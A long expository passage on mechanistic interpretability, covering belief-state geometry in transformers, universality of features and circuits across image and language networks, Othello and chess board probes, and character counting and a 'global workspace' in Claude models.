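Suppose an automaton has two hidden states, A and B. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol, the automaton stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The transition matrix for the symbol 1 then has the row (0.72, 0.08) for A and (0.02, 0.18) for B.

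A predictor starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5), and the first symbol is 1. The first entry becomes 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the second 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13. They add up to 0.5, the probability the predictor should have given to that 1. Dividing both entries by 0.5 gives the new belief (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 changes it to (0.84, 0.16), and a 0 after that to (0.55, 0.45). If the symbols always revealed the state, as the moves do in Othello, this rule would be the transition rule of an ordinary automaton.

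With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a three-state process called Mess3, whose beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre, which showed that the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

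The Mess3 result alone doesn't show that the network stores beliefs, because a network that stored only its next prediction could pass the same test. In the two-state example, the probability of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × (the belief in A), so the prediction determines the belief.

Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the prediction of the second, but the network needs to remember it to predict the third. The distances between the network's representations of different beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

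The full set of beliefs appeared only in all layers together. Shai and colleagues expected the final layer to lose some of this information, since the network can discard distinctions that no longer affect the next symbol. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly, so a network does not need to store them this way to predict well. They did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

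These processes have at most five hidden states. In Othello, giving each possible board its own dimension would take far more than the 512 numbers in the model's stream. Shai and colleagues infer that a network must compress the beliefs in such cases. One way is to store each square along its own directions, as Othello-GPT does.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works one symbol at a time, so fixed-depth transformers face the same problem as with automata. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that one-layer models trained on Mess3 processes treat each earlier symbol as separate evidence. The attention head adds up the corrections each symbol would make on its own, giving older symbols exponentially less weight.

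In the two-state example, a 1 on its own raises the belief in A by 0.24. One step later the correction has shrunk by a factor of 0.8, because the hidden state may have changed. After a run of 1s, the belief in A comes out as follows:

| Number of 1s | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.86 |

The sum overshoots, and after three symbols it is no longer a probability. In the trained models, the activations after attention also formed a fractal, but it differed from the fractal of the true beliefs and closely matched the one the sum predicts. The MLP layer then transformed it into approximately the fractal of the true beliefs.

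The theory also predicted that if a process tends to switch states, the weights should alternate between positive and negative as symbols get older. One attention head's shares can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. One-head models did learn an incomplete version, and adding a second head fixed it. This is good evidence for the account, though it covers one family of small processes and the researchers have not worked out exactly how the MLP makes its correction.

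Deeper models could avoid the approximation. The update is a series of matrix multiplications, which can be grouped in pairs, as permutations can, and the division can be done at the end. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes such a tree of pairwise products for transformers that estimate the process from examples in their input. Its depth also grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

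Other follow-ups move closer to ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave open models sequences from hidden Markov models as input, without further training. A linear map could read beliefs about the hidden state from the residual stream, and editing those beliefs changed the models' predictions. But next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, and the paper concedes that its edits may work only by changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. It also chose processes with fairly predictable symbols.

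*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on natural-looking text shaped by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map from the best layer explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the current state. The map identified that state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a perfect observer and 12.5% for random guessing. One control model also identified the state more often than chance, although its activations did not map well onto the beliefs, so identifying the most likely state is weaker evidence than recovering the whole belief. In this text, the model's beliefs were a noisy version of the correct ones.

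## Whether different networks learn the same structures

When Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 models to track shuffled objects, the models split about evenly between two methods. This matters because most of the findings so far come from one trained network each. Those findings apply to other networks only if different networks learn the same features and circuits, a property called universality.

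### What counts as the same

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four things that people mean by the word.

| Sense of universality | What two networks have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | the same outputs for the same inputs |
| Algorithmic | the same steps of computation |
| Representational | the same information in their activations |
| Implementation | individual neurons or attention heads that do the same job |

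The shuffling models gave the same answers by different steps, so they were functionally but not algorithmically alike.

Olah and colleagues describe a strict test of whether different networks learn the same features and circuits. Researchers would have to study several features closely and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. They would then have to find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

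High correlation is not enough to show that two detectors are the same, because different detectors can respond to nearly the same images. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 photographs show a dog and another 2 show a fur rug. A fur detector is active on all 12, and a dog-body detector is active only on the 10 dog photographs. Their correlation is 0.91, but only the fur detector responds to the rugs.

### Image networks

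Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have quite different layouts. Both also seemed to form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks systematically, and they left open whether most features recur across networks as these low-level ones do.

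*High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes closer to meeting the strict test. It reports matching units at similar depths in four networks, about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. In each network, these units together cover every orientation.

The article also compares weights. In InceptionV1, one group of earlier units responds to fine detail and another to smooth areas, and the two groups feed all the detectors. To look for this arrangement elsewhere, the researchers approximated the weight from an earlier unit u at position p as

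w(u, p) ≈ h(u) H(p) + l(u) L(p).

Here h(u) and l(u) are the unit's shares in two groups and cannot be negative, while H and L are grids of positive and negative weights. For example, a detector for fine detail on the left might have H = (1, −1) and L = (−1, 1) for its left and right halves. A unit with h = 0.9 and l = 0 then has weights (0.9, −0.9), and one with h = 0 and l = 0.4 has weights (−0.4, 0.4).

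In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, optimised images again showed fine detail for one group and smooth areas for the other, and the two grids were nearly mirror images. The method always returns two groups because the researchers ask for two, but it doesn't force them to divide into fine and smooth, so this is good evidence that the same circuit forms in several networks. The evidence covers only the weights leading into the detectors, not how later layers use the detectors.

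The curve circuit may extend beyond convolutional networks too, given the similar sequence of detectors in a vision transformer.

### High-low frequency cells in mice

Olah and colleagues thought it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found in brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

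Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found cells that resemble them, although they were searching more generally for changes to an image that leave a cell's response strong. They recorded cells in the first visual area of the mouse cortex while the animals saw 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each cell's response to any image. With this model they optimised 20 images per cell to differ from one another as much as possible, while keeping the predicted response to each image at least 85% as strong as the response to the cell's best image. This method is much like feature visualisation with a diversity term, applied to living cells.

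The researchers then showed the optimised images to the same mice. The cells they tested responded about 75% as strongly as they did to the best image, so the images were not merely artefacts of flaws in the model.

For many cells, one part of the optimised image stayed the same while the other could show any crop of a certain texture. In 76.5% of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture part had finer detail (higher spatial frequency). Simulated versions of two classic types of visual cell showed no comparable bias under the same procedure. Ding and colleagues say that the cells closely resemble high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help find object boundaries.

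The mouse cells and InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors probably don't detect the same feature. The two groups of units that feed InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine or smooth patterns almost regardless of orientation. The mouse cells are more selective, since their responses fell to 55% when the researchers replaced the fixed part with random patches from photographs. Most of the sampled mouse cells also had the frequency bias, whereas only 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1 are high-low frequency detectors.

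Across the 706 connected pairs of cells in the study, the receiving cell tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the cell feeding it. This fits the idea that the brain builds flexible detectors from more rigid ones, but it does not show that separate groups for fine and smooth patterns feed the mouse cells.

### Does scale make features easier to read?

Comparing features across networks would be easier if larger networks had more interpretable units. They might, because a larger network could give more features a unit of their own instead of storing them in superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues ran an experiment with human volunteers partly to test this. They randomly chose 84 units from each network. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

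The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people predicted units' responses about equally well for all of them. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. When people were shown optimised images as references, more accurate networks tended to be harder to interpret.

These scores measure how readable units are, not whether they recur. Two networks could both score 80% with entirely different features.

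### Othello models of different sizes

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* trained Othello models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time.

Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked at every model size, and their accuracy depended mainly on the layer. In the eight-layer model, it rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. Results for the first layers of the one-layer and four-layer models were similar to those for the first layer of the eight-layer model. In Garg's comparison, a predictor that ignores flips already reaches 81%, so one layer works out some of the flips but not all of them.

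The researchers also tested whether the models use the board. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the model on one, and edited the activations in one layer so that the probe read out the board that the other move would have produced. In the four-layer model with one head, the edit worked about as well as in the full-size model. It had no such effect in the one-layer models, so the researchers concluded that shallow networks represent the board but do not use it.

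That conclusion may be too strong. When the board is edited after a one-layer model's only layer, no later layer can turn the edited board into legal moves. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer model also failed, although the probe was nearly perfect there. The single layer's MLP could still use a partial board that its attention heads had computed, and this test would not detect it.

### Seven kinds of language model

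Yuan and Søgaard compared designs instead of sizes by training GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Li's two sets of games. They criticized earlier work for relying on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how a network arranges its information as a whole, including the spatial relations between squares.

They therefore compared each pair of networks directly. They took both networks' final-layer activations for the same game positions, F₁ and F₂, and looked for a linear map W that minimizes ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. Suppose one network represents two positions as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two networks' vectors for each position are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. A quarter turn maps the first network's vectors exactly onto the second's and raises the similarity to 1.

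The supervised version of the method learned the map from activations paired by position. The unsupervised version matched the two clouds of points without that pairing. The table shows the cosine similarity after mapping, for random games.

| Pair of networks | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| BART and T5 | 84.5% | 81.1% |
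| GPT-2 and Mistral | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| BART and Mistral | 79.1% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 80.1% | 84.9% |

These scores are weaker evidence of a shared board than they look. The compared networks had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top moves on random games were illegal. After training on the full set of almost 24 million games, all seven designs had that error rate below 0.1%, but the study does not report alignment scores for those models.

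A high score also shows only that two networks resemble each other. Two networks that recorded which squares had been played but ignored every flip would align well too. The comparison gives no scores for untrained networks, which would show how much similarity comes from the shared input. Oddly, BART and Mistral match much better when the method is not given the corresponding positions. The abstract claims up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board, which would be more direct evidence, but that figure is not in any of the tables.

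The result about the networks' behaviour is more secure. Seven designs learned to make legal moves almost without error, but when they had to produce two moves in a row, the versions trained from scratch still made errors in 3% to 6% of cases.

### Language models trained from different seeds

A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights and other random choices in training. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested whether GPT-2 models trained with different seeds develop neurons that activate for the same inputs. Only 1–5% of neurons recurred across the models, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The review adds that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, may have obscured features that the models share.

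Bricken and colleagues compared dictionary features as well as neurons. They trained a second one-layer transformer that differed from the first only in its seed, and trained a separate dictionary for it. For each feature in one model, they found the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of the gap may come from having more candidates to match, since there were 4,096 features and 512 neurons.

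Two features that are active on the same tokens can still affect the output differently. For the Arabic feature, the correlation between the two models was 0.91 for activations but only 0.23 for effects on the scores of all possible next tokens. Another pair of features had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their effects. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392", and both strongly promote the full stop that follows. Their effects on other tokens are small and differ between the models, but this may not matter because those tokens were already unlikely.

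Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's effect on the token that came next. On this measure, features with similar activations usually had similar effects.

They call this the most minimal universality one could hope for, because both models had the same architecture and training text. As broader evidence, they cite features for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text that resemble neurons from earlier models with a different activation function. The review cites later studies that found very similar dictionary features across models of different architectures and sizes.

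### When the dictionaries disagree

Some of the mismatch between the two one-layer models may come from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from one network, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. A feature missing from a second network's dictionary may therefore still be in that network.

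In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear with a new seed. The stable features were mainly responsible for reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or formatting.

Unstable features can still reflect real structure in a network. Suppose a network stores some information in a plane, and every point in that plane can occur. One autoencoder may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature's best match in the other autoencoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both autoencoders describe the same plane. Using artificial data with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that autoencoders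 can reliably recover such a subspace while choosing different directions within it.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) extends this idea to whole networks. In both a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, the features learned from two different random seeds point in different directions but match after a rotation. The paper proposes this kind of match as the right definition of universality. It predicts that, after the rotation, methods based on activations, such as probes, will transfer between networks better than methods based on weights.

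A rotation in a space of hundreds of dimensions has many adjustable numbers, so a good match is weak evidence of shared structure without a control, such as the random directions that Chawla and colleagues used for their Othello variants.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that vary

The best-known recurring circuit in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", for example, the head makes "Potter" a more likely prediction the next time "Harry" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) analyses the weights of such heads and presents them as an example of universality in circuits as well as features. The review lists them among several types of attention head found in multiple language models.

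Small networks trained on arithmetic vary more. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks that learned group operations, such as adding hours on a clock or combining two shuffles. On a 12-hour clock, a network could represent hour a as an angle of 30ka degrees, where k is a whole number, and add two hours by adding their angles. To add 9 hours to 4 o'clock:

| | Angle for 4 | Angle for 9 | Sum | Hour at that angle |
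|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 120° | 270° | 390° = 30° | 1 |
| k = 5 | 240° | 270° | 510° = 150° | 1 |

Both networks use the same method and get the right answer, but a direction that tracks the angle in one would be useless in the other. Every network in the study used a variant of one algorithm, but they learned different sets of representations, which in the clock example means different values of k. Networks with the same set could also learn its members in a different order. The paper calls this weak universality. The algorithm can also vary. The review cites a study in which two networks with different starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits for this kind of clock addition.

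The starting weights can decide between k = 1 and k = 5 because both work equally well. For the same reason, they probably also decide which neuron detects a curve and which direction in the residual stream represents Arabic text. But detecting curves, labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" and copying a repeated phrase are useful to nearly any network with the relevant task, and these abilities have recurred in separately trained networks.

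*A Toy Model of Universality* suggests there is still hope for a "periodic table" of features, a fixed list from which each network would learn some. Mathematicians can list the features in advance for group operations, but nobody has such a list for photographs or ordinary text.

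## Whether large language models contain the same structures

The best-understood networks have at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and commercial language models are far larger. A finding from a small network can carry over to a large one in three ways. The large model may contain the same structure. The method that found the structure may still work, even if it finds different structures. Researchers' conclusion about what the model understands may also still hold. Any of these can be true without the others, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

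### Induction heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which analyses transformers with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "Zara Quill smiled and Zara", with one token per word:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at "Quill" now records that the previous token was "Zara".
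2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, looks for positions whose previous token matches the current one. At the second "Zara", its query matches the key at "Quill".
3. The head copies the token it attends to, which makes "Quill" the likely next token.

If the score is 5 at "Quill" and 0 at the other four tokens, "Quill" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key at "Quill" has no information about which token came before.

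*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports heads with this behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The tests used repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. In larger models, some of these heads also match more loosely, for example by attending to the corresponding word in a translation. The heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

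This is the strongest case of a small-model circuit that recurs in large models, but the evidence that the heads matter is weaker there. The researchers showed the heads' causal effects in small attention-only models by removing them, but relied mostly on correlation for large models with MLP layers.

### Places, dates and the contents of boxes

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied probes, the Othello researchers' main tool, to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Other probes predicted the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes worked well for places around the world, less well for places within New York City, and better in larger models.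 Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activation tracks location or date.

A map of this kind is simpler than a board because places like Paris don't move, so the model needs no rule for updating their positions. The evidence that Llama-2 uses its coordinates is also much weaker than the evidence from edits that the Othello model uses its board.

To follow stories and instructions, a model must track changes. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), Kim and Schuster gave models a description of the contents of several boxes and a list of moves between them, then asked what each box held at the end. Of the models they tested, only versions of GPT-3.5, which had trained on large amounts of code, did this to any real extent. Models have improved greatly since, but pretrained models still did not robustly solve the harder levels of the 2026 state-tracking benchmark. These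 behavioural results do not show whether the models that succeed update a stored state or look back through the text for the last relevant move.

### Game boards in general-purpose models

Yuan and Søgaard found that models with large architectures learn to make legal moves when trained only on Othello games, but a general-purpose model has to represent a board using components that also handle everything else. Chess is the natural test because chess games are common on the web.

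*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports 737 linear probes on two unmodified models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct. The prompts contained chess games as lists of moves, and the probes read the residual stream at layer 20 of one model and layer 30 of the other. The paper infers from the probes' accuracy that ordinary language models implicitly learn a representation of chess. That would be the same structure as in Karvonen's models, though nobody trained these networks specifically for chess. How close the match is depends on how much more accurate the probes are than a predictor given only which moves occurred. On Othello, such a predictor reached about 80% accuracy.

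A language model can have access to the board position and still play chess poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on chess with reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves. They gave the models either a description of the current position or the list of moves that led to it. The results were similar, although only the description saves the model from having to work out the position. The researchers concluded that the models lack substantial knowledge of chess, which would mean that difficulty tracking the pieces was not what held them back.

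Other tests examine a model's answers instead of its activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Cooper that gives a pretrained model a list of moves and requires it to state the exact final position. This measures whether the model can state the board, which may differ from whether it uses a board to choose moves.

The newest study of a board game in general-purpose models, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, October 2026), used reinforcement learning to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The prompt gives the current board, so the models don't have to track it. After training, the models chose the best move in 27 to 76% of positions. The original models did so in 0.4 to 8.0% when forced to use the same answer format.

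The trained models' results depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board. The best model's score fell from 73% to 44% when a grid drawn in text characters replaced a description in words. A model with one internal representation of the board for both formats should not lose that much. When the same board was rotated or mirrored, the models also chose the corresponding move only a little over half the time.

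Nagar and Tan also tested boards that no legal game can reach. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models still made ordinary legal moves on them. Nagar and Tan see this as a gap between what the models represent and what they act on, but an ordinary legal move is a sensible response to an unreachable board. Li and colleagues treated the same behaviour in Othello-GPT as evidence that the model uses its internal board. The drop from words to grids is better evidence of a shallow grasp of the game.

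They also report that the model mainly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, while strategic ideas, such as having to block a line, stayed weakly represented throughout training. They used sparse autoencoders trained on general text, because autoencoders trained on a narrow subject can reflect that subject more than the model. But autoencoders trained on web pages may have no features for tic-tac-toe strategy. They also measured how well labelled boards separate along one axis of a t-SNE plot, which distorts distances to make clusters visible. A missing pattern in that plot doesn't rule out strategic features in the model.

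### Counting characters in Claude

The most detailed account of a counter in a large model concerns line breaks. Old emails, source code and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text must determine whether the next word will fit on the line. The text never states the width, and the tokens the model receives are not labelled with their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

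In one prompt, each line holds 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To work this out, it needs the current character count, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of the word it expects next.

The model stores the character count as a position along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along a single direction. A linear probe still predicted the count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the line gets longer. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which cover the range of orientations in the same way.

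A curve lets an attention head compare two quantities. If, in a simplified version, the model instead stored the character count c and the line width w as plain numbers along one direction, the head's score would be their product, c × w. With 45 characters written, the score would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 3,600 for a width of 80. The second score is higher even though that line has 35 characters left, compared with 5 on the first.

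Now let the model store each number as an angle of 2 degrees per character, and let the head turn the count's angle forward by 10 degrees before comparing:

score = cos(2w − 2c − 10°)

With c = 45 and w = 50, the score is cos 0° = 1. With w = 80, the score drops to cos 60° = 0.5 and returns to 1 when c reaches 75. The head therefore responds most strongly five characters before the end of a line of any width.

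One such head is not enough, because its score is the same for 2 characters remaining as for 8 (the cosine of 6° in both cases). The model has several of these "boundary heads", each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. A later layer represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. A dividing plane based on this arrangement separated places with a line break from places without one, with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

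The editing tests resemble the ones on Othello boards. Erasing the six-dimensional count did much more damage at line breaks than elsewhere, but erasing random directions did not. Replacing the count for one position with the average activations for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The bracket counter in OpenAI's weight-sparse model does a similar job with far fewer parts:

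| | Bracket counter | Line counter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | small transformer with few weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| What it estimates | how deeply a list is nested | characters since the last line break |
| How the model stores it | as the value of one channel | as a point on a curve in about six dimensions |
| How the model computes it | one head averages over all earlier tokens | 11 heads in two layers reach an R² of 0.97 |
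| Failure that researchers predicted | an unmatched bracket in a comment | a stray `@@` in the text |

Both counters are approximate. In Claude, each counting head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of the tokens in the line, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. The outputs of heads with different ranges add up to a fairly precise count.

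Gurnee and colleagues predicted the failure by looking at what else the counting heads do. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of these heads attend to the marker `@@`, where it makes sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the line-break prediction was disrupted. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly mostly resembled code or delimiters. As with the bracket counter, the successful prediction is strong evidence for the account.

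These two circuits differ, and researchers found them in different kinds of network, but in both, attention heads gather a rough count and a later head compares it with a threshold. Models at every scale break lines. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which line breaking was among the 400 main clusters of predictions for a model with 70 million parameters. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. Nobody has shown that the smallest models use a curve and boundary heads.

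### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

The line-break study also bears on whether the methods scale. Its researchers first trained probes and edited activations without using sparse autoencoders or similar dictionaries, and made little progress. They had not known to look for the line width separately from the character count, or that the model stores the width only at the line breaks themselves. Nanda and colleagues had a similar problem when probes for black and white discs failed, but in Othello someone could guess the better labels. The researchers studying Claude needed a dictionary of 10 million features to find out which quantities the model represented.

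In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. As in the one-layer model, the method found features that people can name and that change the output. It also missed some. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough of London, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

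A list of features does not explain a computation, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features affect one another. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with learned features and, for one prompt at a time, built an "attribution graph" of how much each active feature contributed to later ones. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, which then contribute to the answer "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

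The researchers say these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt, whereas the curve circuit in InceptionV1 describes what a set of weights does for any image. The line-break study began with such a graph, and turning it into a general account took much more work on synthetic text. Gurnee and colleagues call this difference a complexity tax, because features split a simple curve into many pieces, each with its own interactions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* adds that automatically written labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

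In March 2025, however, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, in which they tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, including on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single autoencoder feature did clearly worse, and small groups of features could fit the training data but generalised less well than the probe. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

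This is a fair test of one use of dictionaries, and for that use the result is hard to dispute. A researcher who already knows which property matters and has labelled examples of it should probably train a probe. Linear probes also read the board better than dictionaries did in the Othello and chess experiments. But Gurnee and colleagues did not know what to probe for, and the dictionary made their progress possible. The negative results are little evidence about this exploratory use, which is harder to evaluate because nobody has a list of what a dictionary ought to find.

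Methods that require a specially trained network have a separate problem with scale. Neither weight-sparse training nor the bridges that link sparse models to dense ones have clearly been extended beyond small networks.

### The global workspace study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which needs no labels or trained dictionary. It finds a direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. Anthropic announced the study on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some are repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

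The lens measures how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final stream at the same or a later position t′, and averages this over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales it, and applies the model's own output step, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over contexts separates consistent effects from those that cancel out. For example, if pushing along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, the average is 2. If a second direction raises it by 4 in one context and lowers it by 4 in the other, the average is 0, so only the first direction counts as a general disposition to say "spider".

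In the study, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. At intermediate layers the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with such a hidden step, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

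The researchers call the activity along these directions the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations and typically involves about 25 directions at a time. To test whether this small part matters, they built vectors for the hidden concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

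They compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed by a theory in neuroscience, which makes a small amount of information available to many brain processes at once and allows it to be reported. In the study's closest equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello, they tested whether one direction serves many purposes by swapping France for another country in prompts about its capital, language and continent. They ran similar swaps for months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Edits to an Othello board succeed far more consistently.

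The study also returned to line breaks. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven wrapped passages and varied the task:

| Task | Numbers visible through the lens | Effect of swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | almost none | none; the line breaks in the same place |
| State the length of a line | yes | the answer changes, for example from 46 to 65 |
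| Give the first letter of that number | yes, most often | the answer changes, for example from F to S |

The model therefore counts characters in two ways that researchers can separate. It uses one count to place line breaks but never states it in words, and it produces the other when a question calls for it. This matters for interpreting small-model results, because a structure that affects one behaviour may play no part when someone asks the model about the same quantity. According to the study, Bogdan and Lindsey found something similar for facts about people in a text. The model stores the same fact in one format for the person under discussion and in another for people mentioned earlier, and can use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

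The J-lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the items are related. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is nothing to read there or because the lens fails. The study doesn't cover how the workspace depends on model size, so small models may have a smaller one, a less reliable one or none at all.

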